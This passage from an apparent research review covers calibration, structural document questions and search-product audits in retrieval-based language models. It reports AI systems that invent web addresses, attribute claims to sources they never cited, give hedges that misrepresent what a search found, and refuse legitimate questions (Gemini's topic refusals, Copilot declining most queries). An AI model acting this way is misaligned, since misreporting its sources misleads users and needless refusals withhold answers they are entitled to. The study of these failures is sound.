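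Xuan and colleagues tested whether all tools make models overconfident or only search does. They gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, factual questions with a search tool and maths problems with a tool for running code. The model answered each set without the tool, with the tool and only instructions for using it, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. They then compared its average confidence in these three conditions on the questions it got wrong every time.

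| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. The questions are the same in each row and every answer is wrong, so search can't have raised confidence by finding the right answer. Xuan and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference. Faulty code often produces an error message, while a search usually returns something, even if none of it is useful. The model may then treat having searched as a reason to trust its answer. This explanation is plausible and resembles Joren and colleagues' suggestion that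 any retrieved text raises confidence, but Xuan and colleagues didn't test it. One test would be to compare searches that return irrelevant pages with searches that return an empty list.

Most of the "severe overconfidence" that the paper attributes to search was present before the model had any tool. The model was already 86% to 88% confident in these wrong answers, and search added 2 to 11 percentage points. Search also made many more answers correct. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 15.5% without a tool to 43.1% after training, and the calibration error after training was 0.528. If the model was about 88% confident in all its answers without search, its calibration error without search was about 0.72. Its overall calibration on this set therefore probably improved, even though it was more confident in its remaining mistakes. On HotpotQA, the same estimate gives an error of 0.67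 without search, compared with 0.699 after training.

Xuan and colleagues then changed the training reward so that it also depended on the model's confidence q, from 0 to 1:

reward for a correct answer = 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)

reward for a wrong answer = −β₂ × q²

Here β₁ and β₂ are positive weights. A correct answer always earns at least 1, and a wrong answer never earns more than 0. An earlier reward lacked this gap, so correct and wrong answers earned the same when the model gave zero confidence. Training the small model with the earlier reward lowered calibration error on Natural Questions to 0.091, but it also lowered accuracy from 43.1% to 22.3%. With the new reward, calibration error fell from 0.528 to 0.303, accuracy rose slightly to 45.5%, and AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.699. These figures cover good and bad searches together.

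### The same questions with a weaker retriever

*BrowseComp-Plus* comes closer to making that comparison. It tests the same agents on the same 830 questions with two retrievers: a keyword retriever that did poorly on them and a much stronger embedding retriever. It also asks each agent for its confidence and reports accuracy and calibration error.

These figures give a rough estimate of how far confidence fell with the weaker retriever. If an agent is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 20.8 points and its calibration error rose by 14.3, so its average confidence fell by only about 6.5 points. The table gives percentages for the stronger retriever first, then the weaker one, and rounds the falls to whole points.

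| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Fall in accuracy | Estimated fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.7 → 19.0 | 44.1 → 51.6 | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.4 → 14.6 | 54.7 → 69.0 | 21 | 7 |
| Opus 4 | 36.1 → 15.5 | 12.8 → 22.0 | 21 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0 → 15.5 | 21.6 → 29.3 | 17 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 42.9 → 28.7 | 40.3 → 46.5 | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 70.1 → 55.9 | 9.1 → 13.5 | 14 | 10 |
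| Sonnet 4 | 36.8 → 14.3 | 24.5 → 29.8 | 22 | 17 |
| o3 | 63.5 → 49.3 | 16.8 → 12.6 | 14 | 18 |

On this estimate, all eight agents became less confident when their retriever got worse, but most not by enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence fell about a fifth as much as its accuracy, and Sonnet 4's about three quarters as much. Only o3's confidence fell more than its accuracy. The estimate assumes that calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which would be wrong for an agent that was sometimes underconfident, so small differences between models mean little. It also averages over all the questions, so it doesn't show whether an agent was less confident on the questions where its searches had failed.

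With the weaker retriever, the agents ran only about one to two more searches per question than the 6 to 24 they ran with the stronger one. The extra searches hardly made up for the difference, and GPT-5 found only 62% of the documents that annotators had marked as evidence, compared with 79% with the stronger retriever.

The citations also got worse with the weaker retriever. The share of GPT-5's cited documents that annotators had marked as evidence fell from 83.4% with the stronger retriever to 71.8% with the weaker one, and GPT-4.1's share fell from 58.5% to 37.0%. This measure doesn't check individual claims, but it shows that the agents often cited other pages when they couldn't find the right ones. GPT-5 still cited something in about 95% of its answers.

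### Search agents in 2026

*K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 300 questions that require finding information on Korean websites. Each agent could search up to 10 times. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Searches when right | Searches when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 31.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.7% | 37.9% | 7.9 | 9.5 |
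| GLM-5.1 | 30.7% | 27.1% | 8.2 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.0% | 17.7% | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 11.3% | 56.6% | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Calibration is still a problem, and accuracy alone doesn't explain it. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were right about equally often, but GPT-5.4-mini's calibration error was more than twice as large. *K-BrowseComp* includes no run without search, so it can't show whether search improves or worsens these models' calibration.

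Most models searched more in the runs that ended in a wrong answer. Hard questions take longer, but an agent that has nearly used up its searches also has a reason to doubt its answer. GPT-5.5 often answered anyway. On a sample of 60 questions, some written by another model, it gave 26 correct answers, 24 wrong ones and 10 non-answers, while Korean speakers with a search engine and 30 minutes per question gave 9, 7 and 44. When GPT-5.5 failed to find the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 70% of the time, compared with about 14% for the humans. However, all the human non-answers came from running out of time, so they may not reflect careful judgement.

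Allowing more searches doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In a separate test on 100 questions, raising the limit from 10 to 20 searches changed accuracy from 29% to 28% for Gemma 4 and from 12% to 16% for a Korean model. Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that many failures happened after the agent had already retrieved relevant pages. In one case, the agent had to identify a television drama before looking for a song from its soundtrack. It settled on the wrong drama early and then searched only for songs from that drama. These searches returned real songs with real lyrics, so nothing in the results showed that the agent had chosen the wrong drama.

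In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models in runs of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently do better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. The study covers agents in general, but late overconfidence would be a particular problem for a search agent, which has to decide near the end of a run whether it has found enough to answer.

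### Deciding to search and recognising a failed search

A model decides whether to search based on what it remembers, but to recognise a failed search it has to judge the pages that came back. A model that is unsure where Shannon was born is right to search, but having been unsure doesn't help it judge whether the article about his childhood in Gaylord answers the question.

Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, tested how useful a model's confidence is for deciding whether to search. In July 2026 they gave 3,000 questions from six benchmarks to three models, which a commercial gateway listed as gpt-5.5, gemini-3.5-flash and claude-sonnet-5. Before any retrieval, each model gave a provisional answer and its confidence. Each model also answered every question both without retrieved text and with up to five retrieved passages. The researchers measured the benefit of retrieval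 as the difference in quality between those two answers. Retrieval improved the answer in about 35% of cases.

Low confidence predicted a benefit from searching only modestly, with an AUROC of 0.588 to 0.633. Confidence also correlated modestly with the quality of the final answer, with a rank correlation of 0.276 to 0.309, where 1 is a perfect match. The benefit is hard to predict from confidence partly because it also depends on the retriever. A model's low confidence in its memory can be justified, but searching still won't help if the retriever finds nothing useful.

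The confidence figures were also much too high. GPT-5.5's stated confidence averaged 85%, but only 36% of its answers exactly matched the expected one. Exact matching rejects some correct answers that are worded differently, so the true gap is probably smaller.

Sah and colleagues then built a system that retrieves only when the model's confidence is below a threshold. The best thresholds were 100% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini and 90% for Claude. The system scored 0.483 on a 0-to-1 measure of how closely an answer's words match the expected answer, compared with 0.467 for always retrieving and 0.401 for never retrieving. Retrieving for the same number of questions, chosen at random, scored 0.459, which suggests that confidence helps to pick the questions where retrieval is useful. The 0.016 advantage over always retrieving is less convincing. On one benchmark, the system scored 0.015 higher than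 always retrieving with GPT-5.5, even though it also retrieved for every question.

The model doesn't report its confidence again after retrieval, and it can't abstain, so it has to answer even when the passages don't contain the answer. A system like this could get better at deciding when to search without getting better at recognising failed searches. To measure that second ability, researchers would have to ask the model for its confidence again after it had read the results.

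The better a model is at deciding when to search, the more important it is that it recognises a failed search. Suppose a model remembers the answers to 40 out of 100 questions, and 40% of searches fail, regardless of the question. If it searches for every answer, 40 searches fail, but it can still answer 16 of those questions from memory. If it searches only for the 60 answers it doesn't remember, 24 searches fail, and it should abstain on all 24 questions because it can't answer any of them from memory.

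## Questions about a document's structure

A bad search is hard to recognise when every passage it returned comes from the right document. This can happen with *document-structure queries*, which ask about parts of a document such as its sections, pages, tables or headings. *PDFTriage* (Saad-Falcon, Barrow and colleagues, 2023) gave two early examples. One user asks, "Can you summarize the key takeaways from pages 5-7?" Another asks which year has the maximum revenue, referring to table 3 without naming it. A person with the document open can answer both questions easily, but a model that receives loose passages may be unable to tell which text was on page 5 or which figures belong to table 3.

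Structural questions differ in how much of the document a model has to see:

| Task | Example | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Locating a part | "What does section 4 conclude?" | The text of the section, with a label that identifies it as section 4 |
| Counting parts | "How many tables are there?" | Every table, or a complete list of them |
| Ordering parts | "Which section follows Methods?" | Both headings, and evidence that no other section comes between them |
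| Asserting that a part is absent | "Is there a glossary?", when there is none | The whole document, or a complete list of its parts |

One well-labelled passage may be sufficient context for finding an article's headline, date and web address. Counting items in a document or showing that something is absent is harder. A single passage from a glossary proves that the document has a glossary, but showing that it has none requires passages that cover the whole document or include a full table of contents.

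### The PDFTriage experiment

Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 an outline of each PDF and five functions it could call. Four fetched pages, sections, tables or figures, and the fifth ran an ordinary search. The researchers compared this system with two retrievers that used embedding similarity, one to rank whole pages and the other to rank 100-word passages. Twelve annotators judged the answers to 908 questions about 82 documents. They ranked the outline-based system's answer first for about 51% of the questions and rated its accuracy 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.6 for page retrieval and 3.4 for passage retrieval.

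That advantage is modest, and it mostly concerns other kinds of question. Only 3.7% of the questions, about 34, were in the structure category. The paper lists "How many sections are there in the document?" as an example of what not to ask, because it is too easy. Someone who can scroll through the document can answer it easily, but a retriever that returns a few passages may never supply the answer.

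Two individual failures are more informative than the averages. In the first, the question was which file formats appear under the heading "Create Using This Format". The structure-aware system fetched the section and listed nine formats. The system that retrieved 100-word passages answered that the document does not provide this information. This was a false claim about the document, though it resembled a careful abstention. The evidence showed only that the retrieved passages lacked the list. In the second, the task was to summarise the second paragraph. The structure-aware system fetched the wrong section, and the passage-based system had no information about paragraph order. Both summarised the wrong text without warning.

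The annotators also rated how close each answer came to saying "I don't know". Passage retrieval averaged 2.3 out of 5, page retrieval 2.1 and the structure-aware system 2.0. The systems without structural information therefore declined to answer slightly more often, but these averages don't show whether they did so on the questions where retrieval had failed.

### How splitting a document removes its structure

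A typical retrieval system loses structural information in several steps:

1. A program extracts the text from the file. Page breaks and font sizes may disappear, so a heading such as "4.2 Regional sales" can become a line like any other.
2. The program cuts the text into passages. The heading stays with the start of its section, so later passages from the same section no longer show where they belong. A cut can also separate a table from its caption.
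3. The retriever scores each passage on its own. The score for one passage doesn't depend on how many similar passages the document contains.
4. The system puts the best matches into the model's input, usually in order of score. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Document Structure Awareness*, point out that this can disrupt the original order, so that text from page 40 may come before text from page 3.

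The model then sees a handful of passages, often without being able to tell how many the system left out.

High retrieval scores give little assurance that a model has enough evidence to answer a question about a document's structure. For the question "How many tables does the report have?", a passage that begins "Table 5 of this report shows" is an excellent match, as are the passages that introduce the other tables. But whether the passages are enough for a count depends on what they cover together, and five passages could each have the highest possible score and still leave out most of the tables.

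### Twelve tables, three of them visible

Suppose a report has 12 tables, and a user asks how many there are. The retriever returns five passages, which between them mention Table 2, Table 5 and Table 9. The model could respond in three ways:

| Response | What the model might write | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Count of the visible tables | "The report has three tables." | Wrong, with no sign of doubt |
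| Hedged lower bound | "The passages I found mention three tables, so the report has at least three. I have not seen all of it." | True, and explains the limit |
| Abstention | "I can't tell from these passages how many tables the report has." | True, but less informative |

The model can miss tables but is unlikely to see ones that don't exist, so "at least three tables" is a better hedge than "probably three" or "about three." "Probably three" still directs the reader to the wrong number, and "about three" suggests that the true number could equally well be two.

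A careful model could go further and infer from the label "Table 9" that the report has at least nine tables, if its tables are numbered consecutively. The model should state that assumption, since some reports restart the numbering in each chapter, and a passage may refer to a table in another publication.

If the model answers "three" and links to the report, the link leads to the right document but doesn't support the answer. "The report has three tables" combines two claims, that there are at least three and that there are no more than three. The passages support only the first, and the full report contradicts the second. A citation checker that reads only the five passages could miss the error, because the other nine tables don't appear in them. If the model had guessed 12, it would have been right, but the passages wouldn't have supported that answer either.

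Sampling several answers from the same five passages is unlikely to reveal the error either, because of the retrieval-state lock-in that Julka described.

### Retrievers that keep headings and order

If a document is short enough, a developer can give the model the whole text instead of splitting it. For longer documents and large collections, several recent systems keep each document's outline and use it during retrieval.

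Xu and colleagues built one such system, RDR2, which adds a routing step between search and answer. An ordinary retriever first finds five passages. For each document they come from, a second model, the router, receives an outline with every heading but only the text near the retrieved passages. The router can label a passage "answer" if it helps to answer the question. It can label a heading whose text is hidden "expand" if the text below it looks promising, and it receives that text in the next step. If it finds nothing to select or expand, it replies "Cannot answer" and stops searching that document. Another model writes the final answer from the selected passages.

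One test question is about the tallest ride at the theme park Six Flags Over Texas. The retriever found passages about a drop tower that was the tallest of its kind when it opened in 2003, and about a tall roller coaster. Given only these passages, the model named the tower but reasonably added that they didn't show whether it was still the park's tallest ride. RDR2's router expanded the heading "Records" and found the right answer, a 400-foot swing ride.

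On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions answered from Wikipedia, RDR2's responses contained 45.3% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.9% without the router. Removing the "expand" label lowered the score to 42.5%. Removing "Cannot answer" lowered it to 42.9%, although the selected passages then contained more of the expected answers (61.2% instead of 57.3%). Those passages were also about 70% longer, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the extra noise harmed the final answers.

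The router was 87.0% accurate on "Cannot answer" in a test set with 123 such cases. DeepSeek-V3 had produced the reference labels, so this measures agreement with another model. More importantly, the router's judgement doesn't reach the user, because the model that writes the answer receives only the question and the selected passages, and its instructions give it no option to decline. RDR2 therefore discards some poor evidence but doesn't answer more cautiously as a result.

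Yu and Liu (2026), in *SF-RAG*, apply a similar idea to academic papers. Their system converts a PDF to text with marked headings and uses a language model to determine how the headings are nested. The system splits long sections into pieces, each of which keeps the full path of headings above it and gets a summary that takes account of the preceding piece. To answer a question, the system selects up to two relevant sections, then takes passages from them in document order until it reaches a length limit.

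On QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, SF-RAG's answers scored 67.09% for word overlap with the expected answers, compared with 49.51% for plain retrieval. Yet plain retrieval was slightly better at finding the annotated evidence, scoring 54.28% compared with 51.67%. So a system can retrieve more of the right text and still answer much worse. Yu and Liu attribute this to plain retrieval scattering its passages over many sections. Their explanation is plausible but less well supported than the answer scores, because their measure of scatter reaches 9.75 on another dataset. That value would require at least hundreds of sections per paper, while the papers in the study average about 18 headings.

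An outline can also be wrong. The program that converted one 61-page paper from PDF found 76 headings, but a manual count found 72. The extra four were a table title and three example prompts. Yu and Liu report that a later validation step corrected these errors. Without that step, a system that counted headings would have given a precise but incorrect answer.

Some documents have no clear headings. For these, *Zero-Shot Document Understanding using Pseudo Table of Contents-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to divide the text by topic and write a title for each part. This can help a retriever find the right passage, but it would be a poor basis for answering "How many sections are there?", because the model created the sections.

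*VikingRAG* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stores each document like a folder on a computer and gives the model four tools. "Search" finds similar passages, "List" returns the contents of one folder, "Grep" looks for exact words within a folder, and "Read" opens an item. In one example, a student asks whether a course requires a textbook. The search returns the start of the right syllabus, which gives the instructor and timetable but doesn't mention books. The model opens it, finds no answer, lists the neighbouring passages and searches them for words such as "textbook". It then finds a line about an "optional accompanying textbook" and answers no.

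Across six datasets, VikingRAG used 11.6% to 51.9% as many tokens as the two most accurate competing systems, with similar accuracy. A version that uses fewer tokens first tries a single search, then starts a longer one only if a model judges the evidence insufficient. This judgment was correct for 77.5% to 93% of questions, depending on the dataset, and the model wrongly accepted insufficient evidence for 3% to 14.4%. With a simpler prompt, it did so for 8% to 29.7%. The better prompt made the model first list what the evidence had to establish, such as the right entity, date and scope. Gao and colleagues found that the remaining errors reduced accuracy only slightly, partly because the longer search often wouldn't have found enough evidence either, but the user still gets an answer based on insufficient evidence.

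The designs of these systems suggest that they would differ in how well they count a document's parts, though none was built mainly for that. RDR2's router receives every heading, but the model that writes the answer does not. SF-RAG passes on headings only for the sections it selects. VikingRAG could list a report's chapters or search the whole report for the word "Table", so it has the best chance of finding all 12 tables. These are inferences from the designs, because the questions in all three studies mainly concern the content of documents rather than the number of parts.

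### Abstention on MMLongBench-Doc

The best available figures on abstention with long documents come from MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of 1,082 questions about 135 PDFs averaging 47.5 pages. According to *Sculpting the Vector Space* (2026), 20.6% of the questions are unanswerable. Few questions are purely structural, but the unanswerable ones test whether a model can recognise that something is absent.

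Overall accuracy is weak evidence on this question because it combines unsupported answers with other mistakes. Jeong and colleagues report accuracy of 49.7% for GPT-4.1, 64.7% for their own system and 65.8% for human experts. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) separates unsupported answers from other mistakes for two small open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B. The models received the correct pages for answerable questions and the three best keyword matches for unanswerable ones. The table shows how often they abstained.

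| Instructions | Qwen3-VL, unanswerable | Qwen3-VL, answerable | Gemma 3, unanswerable | Gemma 3, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 45.5% | 6.2% | 43.9% | 6.3% |
| Abstain if the evidence is lacking | 74.6% | 27.7% | 73.4% | 35.1% |
| Reason first, and abstain if the evidence is lacking | 85.5% | 19.9% | 70.1% | 32.5% |

Without an instruction to abstain, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 both answered more than half of the unanswerable questions. The instruction greatly reduced this, but it also made them reject many questions for which they had the right pages. Reasoning before answering reduced both kinds of error in Qwen3-VL and raised its accuracy on answerable questions from 41.4% to 53.0%, about the same as without the instruction. It made little difference for Gemma 3.

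A correct "Not answerable" in this test doesn't prove that the model can tell when a document lacks the answer. A model that reads three pages of a 47-page document can tell only that those three pages lack it. The model still gets full credit because the benchmark's annotators have already determined that the rest of the document lacks it too.

The same study tested the loss of structure more directly, with questions whose evidence lies in the page layout. Qwen3-VL received the correct pages in different forms. With plain extracted text, it answered 28.0% correctly and abstained on 20.3%. With text that kept some of the formatting, it answered 37.3% correctly and abstained on 10.2%. With formatted text and page images, it answered 50.8% correctly and abstained on 0.8%. The model abstained more when layout information was missing, as it should. But it still answered about half the questions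 wrong in every case (the remainder after correct answers and abstentions), so the extra abstentions didn't make wrong answers less common.

Larger models also had room to improve. *DocLens* (2025), which uses several cooperating agents to find and read the relevant pages, raised accuracy on the unanswerable questions by 8.2 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 13.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are more than a year old, and the leading models of 2026 may well do better. None of these studies reports abstention rates on DocBench, another benchmark for long documents.

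Errors in the answer key limit what MMLongBench-Doc can show about structural questions. *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (2026) describes a question that asks for all the sections discussing the experimental setup, where the expected answer omits the methodology section, which also discusses it. For another question, the expected answer is "Not answerable", although the document gives three percentages that add up to the right figure, 18%. A model that read the whole document carefully could be marked wrong on both. *XL-DocBench* (2026) may be a more reliable test. Its questions come with a median of 211 pages of documents, 218 of its 1,519 questions are unanswerable, and 194 experts with access to the full documents checked the questions.

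### What a direct test would need

None of these studies varies the retriever's confidence on structural questions and records both the answers and the citations. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* comes closest. For questions that require several pages, the researchers gave Qwen3-VL all the necessary pages and then removed one. Accuracy fell from 39.2% to 15.9% without the page that the retriever had ranked highest, and to 18.5% without the one it had ranked lowest. Losing the lowest-ranked page therefore reduced accuracy almost as much as losing the highest-ranked one. This is consistent with the point that good matches reveal little about what is missing, but the experiment did not vary the retrieval scores, and it graded only the answers.

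A direct test could use the report with 12 tables. Researchers would ask the same question while giving the model passages that mention three tables, then six, then all 12, and finally the report's own list of tables. Some models would also see the retrieval scores. For each answer, researchers would record the number given, the model's stated confidence and the pages it cites. A model that answers "three", "six" and "twelve" with equal confidence is counting the tables in the passages without judging whether it has seen them all.

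The following predictions are inferences from how retrieval works, not findings. Showing the model high retrieval scores could make it state a wrong count more confidently, because the passages do match the question. Its citations would probably look sound, since they would all lead to the right report. False claims of absence should also be common, because passages that don't mention a glossary look the same whether or not the report has one. A model that accounts for having only excerpts could still avoid all three errors, and the results for Qwen3-VL suggest that instructions can make a large difference. A simple test would be to tell the model that it has five passages out of 200.

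## Audits of search products

An auditor of a live product can't choose the passages the model receives and usually can't see them. The auditor has only the question, the answer and its links. But an audit covers everything that shapes what a user gets, including the search index, the company's instructions to the model and its rules on which topics to avoid.

Most of the examples come from two 2025 audits. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested in February 2025 whether eight products could identify news articles from excerpts. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged four assistants' answers to news questions in May and June 2025. Companies have released newer models, so the error rates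 are out of date, but the range of failures is still useful to know.

### What users see when a search goes wrong

| What the user sees | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Gemini declined to identify excerpts that seemed to be about politics, and suggested Google Search |
| Partial answer | ChatGPT identified a *San Francisco Chronicle* article and its publisher but gave no web address |
| Hedge | ChatGPT and Perplexity wrote that they could not access the Norwegian broadcaster NRK's content and had provided search results instead |
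| Unmarked answer, probably from memory | In late May 2025, Gemini named Francis as the current pope, with no link, although he had died in April |
| Link to a copied page | ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article |
| Invented address | Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT linked to plausible NRK pages that did not exist |

Only the refusal and the hedge indicate to the user that something is missing, but neither reliably shows what the search found. Gemini refused because of the topic, even when the publisher allowed Google to use its pages. The hedge was misleading because the search results from ChatGPT and Perplexity included pages from NRK's own site.

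It is hard to tell when a model has answered from memory. Gemini's wrong answer about the pope could also have come from an old web page. ChatGPT made the same mistake but linked to the Wikipedia article about the Finnish broadcaster Yle, which doesn't contain the claim. A reader who saw that link would reasonably assume that ChatGPT had looked the answer up.

Some assistants also treated a failed search as evidence of what a broadcaster had reported. According to BBC/EBU, ChatGPT claimed that the German broadcaster ZDF had no information on the football World Cup, and Perplexity claimed that ZDF had none on Vladimir Putin. ZDF had covered both. In another case, Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian public broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

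### How often the products admitted failure

The Tow Center took excerpts from ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked each product to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. It chose excerpts that brought up the original article within the first three results when pasted into an ordinary Google search, so the right page was easy to find. The researchers graded the answers by hand on the article, the publisher and the address.

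Overall, the products answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, signalled doubt in 15 responses and never declined to answer, so at least 119 of its wrong answers (89%) had no warning. Every product except Copilot was more likely to give a wrong answer than to admit a limitation.

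The test also used blocked crawlers as a rough stand-in for failed searches. Publishers can ask a company's crawler, the program that collects web pages, to stay away from their sites. The researchers expected a product to decline to answer when a publisher had blocked its crawler, because it shouldn't have had the article. But blocking was a poor guide to what a product could find, so an auditor can't use it to separate answers with good evidence from those without. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked its crawler, perhaps from copies on other sites. Gemini gave only one completely correct answer, although ten of the 20 publishers allowed its crawler.

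The task was also unusual, since few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from. A retriever that works well on ordinary questions may do badly on this task. But the task has a clear right answer, and a model that received the text of a candidate page could compare that text with the excerpt.

### Fewer refusals, more errors?

Copilot declined more questions than it answered, although none of the 20 publishers had blocked its crawler. Its refusals prevented some wrong answers but also left users without answers that a normal web search would have found. Error rate alone therefore doesn't show how useful a product is, since one that declined every question would make no errors.

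The paid products had the opposite problem. Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 each gave more correct answers than the free Perplexity and Grok 2, but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined less often. An invented example with 200 queries shows how both can happen:

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 80 | 70 | 50 | 75% | 53% |
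| Paid | 90 | 100 | 10 | 95% | 47% |

The paid version answers 40 more questions, which adds 10 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. It is better only for users who gain more than three times as much from a correct answer as they lose from a wrong one. Someone looking for ideas might accept that trade-off, but a journalist checking a source probably wouldn't. Neither the number of correct answers nor the error rate is enough on its own to show this trade-off.

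In mid-2025, the assistants in the broadcasters' study refused 17 of 3,113 questions, about 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC test. The BBC/EBU study also cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to 0% in August 2025. NewsGuard linked this fall to an increase in false information on news topics.

The BBC's own results don't show the same trade-off. Between its two rounds of tests, six months apart, refusals fell from 13 to 1 and the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Better retrieval or better models could have reduced both. The comparison is loose because the questions changed and the BBC used paid versions of three of the four assistants in the first round but free versions in the second. An overall refusal rate also can't show how often an assistant answered from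 poor evidence.

The differences between questions give a rough indication of how the assistants handle uncertainty. Excluding problems with sources, 47% of answers about the death toll of the 2025 Myanmar earthquake had a significant fault, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Reports of a death toll soon go out of date and contradict each other, so hedges would be useful here. Yet the journalists repeatedly criticised the assistants for failing to express uncertainty. One BBC evaluator complained that Gemini offered explanation when the right answer was "we don't know".

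The BBC/EBU toolkit for developers lists both an over-confident tone and refusal to answer legitimate news questions as errors, so a company can't avoid both just by making its assistant more cautious.

### Links that don't support the answer

Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of the 2,709 answers to the core questions. This category includes links that don't support the claim, missing links and false statements about where information came from. Inaccuracy affected 20%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini gave no link to any specific page in 42% of its answers.

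In one answer about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini repeatedly attributed its explanation to Canada's CBC News, but none of its five links led to CBC. The journalists found such attributions in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. They had begun each question by asking the assistant to use their own organisation's sources where possible, and BBC/EBU suggest that Gemini may have followed this request only by naming the organisation as a source. Ordinary users rarely make such a request, so the 31% may overstate the sourcing problems they would encounter.

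Other answers had too many links. For a question about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Flemish broadcaster VRT but cited only three. The other six included articles on first-class train seats and a 2012 mumps outbreak. A long list can make a search look thorough even when most of the results were useless.

Deep-research products run many searches and write long reports, so they should in principle have more chances to find support for their claims. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine products and modes in August 2025 on 303 questions; 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts. A language model split each answer into statements and checked every relevant one against all the sources the product listed. For the debate questions, it also rated how confident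 the answer sounded, from 1 to 5. The researchers called an answer overconfident if it gave only one side and scored 5.

| Product | Relevant statements with no support | Citation accuracy | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5, web search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 16.4% |
| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 11.2% |
| You.com, deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 19.6% |
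| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 0.0% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 5.6% |

Citation accuracy here is close to citation precision. Gemini's citation accuracy is 40.3% in the written results but 50.3% in the results table.

The two GPT-5 rows are the most relevant to retrieval uncertainty. Deep research left far fewer statements unsupported than ordinary web search, but the share of overconfident answers was almost the same, so the strength of the wording apparently didn't follow the strength of the evidence. Copilot almost never sounded fully confident, and 90.2% of its relevant statements had no support. Its caution may have been appropriate, or it may have used the same mild tone for everything. The results can't show which, because they don't compare tone and support answer by answer, and the support figures also include the 135 expert questions.

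Some of the support figures also need caution. The automatic judge's decisions on support correlated at only 0.62 with human labels. The researchers left out the roughly 15% of listed pages that wouldn't load, so a statement supported only by one of those pages would count as unsupported. Perplexity's 97.5% is particularly hard to explain. Its average report had about six citations, three or four of them accurate, but fewer than one relevant statement with support, so most of the accurate citations would have to belong to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. GPT-5's deep-research mode scored exactly 87.5% on three other measures with quite different definitions, a coincidence that makes its results a little less trustworthy.

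A simpler test had similarly poor results. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots every day in September 2025 for the five most important news events in Quebec, with a link for each. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, only 311 of the 839 links they gave led to an actual article, and only 142, about one in six of the total, led to an article that fully matched the chatbot's summary.

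### Repeats in 2026

Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership research company, repeated the broadcasters' study with 60 queries each to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and presented the results in January 2026. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports significant errors in 46% of answers, compared with 45% in the international study, and serious sourcing problems in 27%, compared with 31%. But the 27% appears to be the average of ChatGPT's 38% and Perplexity's 17%, because Gemini's entry is only "no sources". The international study counted an answer without sources as a sourcing failure, and doing the same here would make the Polish result much worse.

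Significant errors were more common on specialised topics. At least one appeared in 33% of answers based on national newspapers and 60% of those based on specialist magazines. One possible reason is poorer search results, since fewer pages cover specialised topics.

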